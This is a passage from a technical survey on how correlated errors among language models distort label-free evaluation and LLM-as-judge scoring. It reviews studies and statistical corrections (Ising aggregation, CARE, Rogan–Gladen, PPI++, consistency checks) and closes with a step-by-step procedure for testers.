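Two other studies found similar numbers of effective votes. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four-option questions. Their average error correlation was 0.285, which makes the seven models' votes equivalent to 2.58 independent votes. The best model was right on 95.3% of questions, while the most common answer among the seven was right on 88.6%.

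*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel to check whether product descriptions supported stated facts such as a colour or material. Seven models were given three prompts each, making 21 judges. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Using different models improved accuracy more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

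Their results for the full panel were more favourable than Kohli's. The panel was right on 95.0% of products, and no single judge did better. An expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and found none that needed changing, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 3%.

The comparison with single judges is partly circular, however. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a product's original, machine-made label as correct without review whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened for 89% of the products. On those products, the panel counted as right by definition, and any judge that disagreed with it counted as wrong. Experts decided the other 1,416 cases, and the panel was right on 786 (56%).

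### Questions that every model gets wrong

Error correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in a group are wrong on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them err independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three err independently, they will all be wrong on 12.5% of questions. But if the number of wrong models on each question is always zero or two, they will never all be wrong together, and if it is always one or three, they will all be wrong on 25% of questions.

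Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all got the same problem wrong. This happened on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1–2.3%.

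The gap between the actual and predicted rates grew with the number of models. Chen attributes this to a small set of questions that all the models get wrong. Suppose all the models get the same 5% of questions wrong, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Two models will then both be wrong on about 6% of questions. Ten models will all be wrong on about 5%, and adding more models can't reduce the rate below 5%.

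Even a perfect method of choosing pseudo-labels from the models' answers will mislabel any problem that every model gets wrong. On MATH-500, this was the case for 5.2% of the problems. Chen found similar rates on harder mathematics problems (4.4%, with 67 models) and on competitive programming (7.9%, with 18 models), though the programming figure comes from only five failures among 63 problems.

### Two models accepting the same false claim

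Gorbett and colleagues separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then their rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. The terms are 4.0% and 5.8%, so the overlap is 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

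The formula helps explain why pairing models from different families brought little benefit in the experiments. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

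| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family. But their false agreement was only about one point lower with mass-mean probes, and it was slightly higher with logistic probes. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were also less accurate than average, which made mixing look worse. When the researchers removed them, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic probes. With mass-mean probes, it was 8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs.

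Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester would learn more by measuring a pair's shared errors than by checking whether the two models come from the same family.

Testers can detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims about which of two numbers is larger. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The tester doesn't know which claims are false, but can see that both models accepted both claims in six pairs. One claim in each pair must be false, so the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. The true rate is 10%, but the tester can't detect the other four cases because the models didn't both accept the true claim as well.

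The share of false agreement that this lower bound accounts for varies with the models and the questions. The models' text answers were biased towards "yes", so they accepted both claims more often. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this bias, the bound accounted for 30–78% of false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, it accounted for 5–77%.

Models that rarely contradict themselves can have a lower bound close to zero and still share many errors. The bound also depends on well-written pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept them will appear to share an error.

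### When shared errors change the ranking

A model's score against a reference model is the share of questions that both get right, plus the share on which both give the same wrong answer. If all the models being tested repeat the reference's mistakes equally often, their scores rise by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If some repeat them more often than others, the ranking can change.

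In the next table, a reference model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 75 |
| Correct answers that match the reference | 70 | 67 |
| Score if X and Y each repeat 5 of its mistakes | 75 | 72 |
| Score if X repeats 5 and Y repeats 10 | 75 | 77 |

In the last row, X is more accurate, but Y ranks first because it makes more of the same mistakes as the reference. Shared mistakes also put the best model last in the earlier three-model example.

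Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others on HELM. Whichever model served as the reference, the measured accuracy of weaker models was too high, because mistakes they shared with the reference counted as correct. The inflation was often larger for models from the same developer as the reference. The measured accuracy of stronger models was too low, because they lost marks when they answered correctly and the reference did not.

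Goel and colleagues found a case in which a judge reversed the order of two models. They had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

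Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. These results can't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because the researchers didn't vary similarity while keeping everything else about the models the same.

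Accurate models tend to share errors, which may harm rankings less than it seems. If the strongest models repeat one another's mistakes most often, the extra credit goes mainly to models that belong near the top anyway. This could help explain why methods like those Rozza and colleagues tested can rank models well while overestimating their accuracy.

An accurate model whose errors are unusual, perhaps because its developer used different training data, is most at risk of being scored too low, because it gets less credit for shared mistakes than its rivals do.

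### From multiple choice to free text

Most of these measurements come from tasks with a short list of possible answers. Free-text answers, like numerical ones, can be wrong in many more ways, so agreement between models should be better evidence that an answer is correct.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some support for this. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano by asking each question 50 times. Ding compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was 0.20–0.38 on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and 0.31–0.59 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Wrong answers on AIME were often scattered across many numbers.

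Agreement was still a weak sign of correctness, especially for the largest model. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The chance rates in the table account for each model's tendency to choose particular letters when it is wrong.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong option | Rate | Chance rate |
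|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the result for Opus was not statistically significant. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all four models chose D, but the key listed B.

The order of the options can also create agreement that would not occur in free text. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Testers can reduce this by showing each model the options in a different order.

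Multiple choice can also hide questions that no model knows how to answer. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Among 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. But after removing the options from 79 GPQA questions, Chen found ten (12.7%) that every model got wrong. Five LLM judges marked these answers, so errors shared by the judges could have affected the result. The 12.7% figure also doesn't measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer, the kind of error that would mislead a tester using pseudo-labels.

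The panel results apply more directly to free text, because an LLM judge usually chooses from a short list of verdicts even when grading an essay. But the judges in Kohli's study mostly labelled short passages, and Kohli warns that error correlations may differ when judges grade open-ended writing or review code.

On creative tasks, models can give similar answers without making any mistake. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

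Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed this description but found heavy repetition. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

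Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared answers by meaning and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt also passed this threshold. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remained unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have varied more.

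Scoring these metaphors by their similarity to other models' answers would give high marks to river metaphors and low marks to rarer comparisons. The scores would measure how conventional each metaphor was, so a model could raise its score by becoming less original.

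## Correcting for shared errors with outside information

A tester who has only the models' answers cannot detect a mistake that all the models make. To correct for shared errors, the tester has to add an assumption about how the errors are related, a logical rule that correct answers must obey, or labels from a trusted source.

### Modelling which judges vote together

Dawid and Skene's method treats every vote as independent evidence, so it counts a duplicated opinion twice. Suppose judge 1 is right 80% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 are each right 75% of the time but always vote alike. Judge 1 votes "yes" and the other two vote "no". If "yes" and "no" are equally often correct, treating the votes as independent gives "no" a 69% chance of being right, whereas counting judges 2 and 3 as a single judge lowers that to 43% and makes "yes" the likelier answer.

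Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate this kind of dependence from unlabelled votes. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose atoms influence one another. Write Jⱼ = 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For a given true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

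exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive when judges j and k tend to vote yes together.

In the simpler version of the model, the links W are the same whichever answer is true, so they cancel out when the method compares the two answers. The best rule is therefore still a weighted vote, with weights estimated to account for the overlap.

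In the fuller version, the links depend on the true answer, so the pattern of agreement is evidence about that answer. For example, judges might be divided over harmless comments but nearly unanimous about toxic ones, occasionally in the wrong direction. A near-unanimous vote of "harmless" would then suggest that the comment is toxic. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a setting like this, as more judges vote, the best rule's error rate falls to zero, while a rule that assumes independence keeps making errors at a fixed rate, even if each judge beats chance.

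They tested both versions with six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. The table shows how often each method's combined verdict was right.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same links for both answers | Ising, links depend on the answer |
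|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains required no labels, but they required 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task and a fairly large panel. With six judges, the fuller model has 43 unknowns, and the votes provide 63 independent frequencies for estimating them. With four judges, the model has 21 unknowns and the votes provide only 15 frequencies, too few to determine them all.

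The method assumes that links between pairs of judges explain all the extra agreement. That may be wrong when some items mislead every judge, as Chen's results on MATH-500 suggest.

### Separating quality from shared biases

Judges can also agree because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as an answer's length. The method that Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, propose tries to separate such features from quality. For numerical scores, it works as follows:

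1. Calculate how closely each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges' scores.
2. Split the resulting table into two parts. One contains a small number of links between particular judges, and the other reflects a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as biases.
4. Weight each judge's score by how strongly it responds to the quality factor.

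This version is called CARE-SVD. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles verdicts such as pass or fail. It uses the links from step 2 to sort the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then uses the relations among all three groups to estimate how judges behave at each combination of quality and bias.

The outside information enters in step 3, as the assumption that quality causes more shared variation than any bias does. If the judges respond more to length than to quality, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to pick the right factor when this assumption is in doubt.

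Their tests used 11 to 20 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD's combined scores were closer to the reference ratings than those of any other method. Its error was up to 26.8% lower than the majority vote's, and 3% to 25% lower than that of the best alternative on each dataset, which was usually more accurate than the majority vote.

The results were less consistent on six datasets of categories and preferences. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six, by 3 to 21 percentage points. CARE-SVD was the most accurate method on two but was less accurate than the majority vote on three. A tester without an answer key might not know which version to trust.

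CARE can also help show what the judges are responding to. On peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, one hidden factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. In another test, the judges graded empty answers, such as the single word "Solution", against a correct reference answer. The majority vote accepted 44–67% of these answers, depending on the wording, while CARE-Tensor accepted 0–50%.

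### When the reference set shares the judges' errors

Human ratings are an obvious check on a panel of judges, but the raters may share some of the judges' biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how to estimate the correlation between their errors from at least two judges and two reference sets, without assuming that either set is free of shared errors.

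The method assumes that a judge's score is the sum of true quality, an error common to all the judges, and an error of its own. A reference score is the sum of true quality, some multiple of the judges' common error, and an error of its own. Let K be the covariance between two judges' scores, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each reference set, and P the covariance between the two sets. The variance of true quality is then

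(KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

Suppose K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.0, M₂ = 1.4 and P = 1.0. The formula gives 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, so the judges' common error has a variance of 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The first set's covariance with the judges is also 1, so true quality explains all of it and the set is clean. The second set's covariance is 0.4 higher, so that set shares some of the judges' error. A tester who assumed the second set was clean would estimate the variance of the common error at 0.4, half its true value.

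The model also implies that every pair of judges should have the same covariance, which a tester can check before using the formula. Sunkavalli tried two real panels, and both failed this check. One was a panel of three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other was a panel of six LLM judges from different providers marking 499 answers to mathematics and science questions. In each panel, the covariances varied more than twice as much as the check allows.

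Sunkavalli also tried the formula on the LLM panel despite the failed check, using artificial reference sets whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' common error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so even the set with a correlation of 0 looked heavily contaminated. The last estimate is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Even if a panel passes the check, a prompt template shared by all the judges can give them an additional shared error that none of the tests can separate from the common one. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on panels with a shared template, which rules out many ordinary panels. The estimator also can't work when the judges and the reference sets all use a coarse scale such as 1 to 5, no matter how many reference sets there are.

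### Checking forecasts for contradictions

A tester can sometimes catch an error by checking whether one model's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of the probabilities is too high. A trader who could sell one ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its party wins, would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

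Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this kind of test in 2023. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten logical rules and put every violation on a common scale. One of their two measures is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the forecaster gives an event a probability p and its opposite a probability q, the measure is

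−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, where the same gap changes the odds more.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The questions were about events between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score.

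On 242 questions from prediction markets, the correlation was 0.85 using their other measure, which is based on a statistical test. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.49 using the trading measure. The plots show only 14 forecasters for the first result and 12 for the second, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for the first and includes zero for the second. Several forecasters were the same model with different prompts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

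Some checks on conditional probabilities had correlations with accuracy above 0.9, such as the check that the chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Other checks predicted accuracy poorly.

A forecaster can satisfy every consistency rule and still be wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10%, while another gives them 10% and 90%. Both are consistent, but they can't both be well informed. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts followed the rules the system used more closely, but they did not improve on other rules or become more accurate.

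Consistency is therefore more useful for rejecting forecasters than for certifying them. Repeating a popular mistake can raise a model's agreement with other models, but it doesn't improve the model's consistency or its results on the pairs of opposite claims that give a lower bound on false agreement.

### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

Trusted labels give a tester direct evidence of how often the pseudo-labels are wrong. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers. Experts check a random sample of 200 of the model's other answers and find 110 right and 90 wrong. The judge had passed 99 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones, or 90% and 40%. If the model's accuracy is a, the judge should pass a share of

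0.9a + 0.4(1 − a).

Setting this equal to 0.70 gives a = 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The divisor, 0.50, is the judge's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this difference, called Youden's J, to measure whether a judge is good enough for the correction to be reliable. A one-point error in the overall pass rate moves the corrected accuracy by two points when J is 0.5 and ten when J is 0.1.

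An alternative called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the model's accuracy on the labelled answers, which is 55% in the example. The judge passed 67.5% of those answers and 70% of the unlabelled ones, so the model probably did slightly worse than usual on the labelled sample. To correct for this, PPI++ multiplies the 2.5-point difference by a weight and adds the result to the 55%. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 56.5%. If the judge were useless, the weight would be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about 55%.

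Neither correction requires the judge and the model to err independently. If they share misconceptions, the judge will pass many of the model's wrong answers, and the labelled sample will show this. But the labelled answers must be representative and should come from the model under evaluation.

### When one correction for two models makes things worse

To use fewer labels, a tester might measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use those rates to correct another model's score too. Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

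| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model, but the raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction increased the error, and its entire 95% interval, from −49 to −19 points, wrongly showed Gemma as less accurate.

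When both models have the same correction, the difference between their corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J. If J is positive, this division enlarges the gap but can't change which model is ahead. Here, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33.

Both judges in the study made this mistake, and the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind even though the two models are from the same family.

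Separate corrections removed most of the bias in biology, but changing the formula is not enough with a judge this poor. The Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its interval, from +6 to +24 points, narrowly missed the true value.

In mathematics, the judge seemed about equally good at marking the two models, because the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet using the same correction for both models gave Qwen a clear lead when they were practically tied. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction.

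### How many labels a judge can save

Combining trusted labels with a judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone, but there is a limit. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that applies to several standard methods, including PPI++. Let s be the share of items that have only a judge's verdict, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. Adding the judge multiplies the variance of the estimate by

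1 − sρ².

Even with unlimited verdicts, the tester needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as without the judge. In the earlier example, with an accuracy of 60%, ρ² is 0.29, so the judge can save at most 29% of the labels.

The formula implies that a judge saves less than half of the labels if it makes at least as many marking errors as the model makes mistakes. Such a judge fails at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at most half of the answers it fails are wrong. If the model is wrong at rate f and the judge's verdicts are better than chance, ρ² is at most (½ − f) / (1 − f), which is always below ½. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the largest possible saving is 37.5%.

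This limit matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better judge. A judge can still reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if grading answers is much easier than producing them.

The limit would not apply if the tester already knew the judge's error rates exactly. More verdicts would then keep making the estimate more precise. But these rates usually come from another model's answers, and Fiedler's results show that this can go badly wrong.

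Shen and colleagues propose a compromise that restricts the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. In the earlier example, the judge's pass rate estimated from the labels would be roughly 86–93% for right answers and 34–46% for wrong ones. The method then finds the combination of accuracy and error rates within those ranges that best fits all the data.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Applying it separately to items where the judge was more confident and items where it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, the estimate can be biased if a range excludes the true rate. In Shen and colleagues' analysis of fixed error rates, more data do not remove such a bias.

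### Using labelled and unlabelled items together

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several classifiers at once with only a few labels. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, its method keeps trusted labels fixed throughout, uses the classifiers' probabilities as well as their answers, and estimates how those probabilities vary together. It therefore does not have to assume that the classifiers err independently.

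With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points on five tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. The next-best method was off by 3.4. For expected calibration error, the method's estimates were off by an average of 1.9 points and the next-best method's by 3.8. Estimating calibration error as accurately from labels alone would have taken 539 labels on average. Compared with using labels alone, the method reduced the error in the accuracy estimates by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, but only 1.6 with 100.

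A few labels can also show where a model succeeds and fails. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy at each level of difficulty, school grade or question length. Suppose a model is right on half of the labelled hard questions, and the judge's average score is 0.60 on those questions but 0.55 on all the hard questions. The labelled ones were probably a little easier than the rest. If accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in judge score, the estimate falls from 50% to 46%. The method learns this rate separately for each part of the range, and it combines judge scores with other signals, such as the model's stated confidence.

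Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50 to 200 labels. It reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 5.5 compared with using labels alone, while the best alternative method reduced it by a factor of 2.6. However, the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which is much stronger than the models it judged (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B). The tests also estimated the models' accuracy only on the 500 questions in each benchmark. The gain is smaller when estimating accuracy on new questions, and the theory limits it to a factor of 2.5 when 200 of the 500 are labelled.

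### A procedure for testers

The evidence supports the following procedure for a tester with several models, many unlabelled questions and enough money for a few hundred labels:

1. Group related models before testing. Put models from the same developer, or built on the same base model, into one group. When testing one of them, leave the whole group out of the reference.
2. Label a random sample of about 200 questions, including some on which every model agrees, because that is where shared errors are hardest to see. Don't show the labellers any model's answers, which could pass the models' errors on to the labels.
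3. Use these labels to report each pair's error correlation, how often the two models give the same wrong answer, and the panel's effective number of votes. With 200 labels, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.3 is roughly 0.13, which is enough to find closely related pairs. Add them to the groups from step 1, even if their developers differ.
4. If an LLM judge marks the answers, report its pass rates for right and wrong answers separately for each model, with intervals. Correct each model's score with labels for its own answers. If J is close to zero for either model, find a better judge or use the labels alone.
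5. To compare two models that give short answers, spend the remaining labels on questions where their answers differ. Where the answers are the same, both models are right or both are wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference between them. Keep these labels separate from the random sample when estimating each model's accuracy.
6. Report a tie if the interval for the difference includes zero. If the ranking comes from pseudo-labels, also report a tie when a plausible difference in how often the two models repeat the reference's mistakes could account for the lead.

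Suppose models A and B give different answers to 150 of 1,000 questions. Labelling those 150 shows that A is right on 70 of them, B on 55 and neither on 25. A therefore leads by exactly 1.5 percentage points on this test, although the tester has labelled only 15% of it. For new questions of the same kind, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the tester should report a tie.
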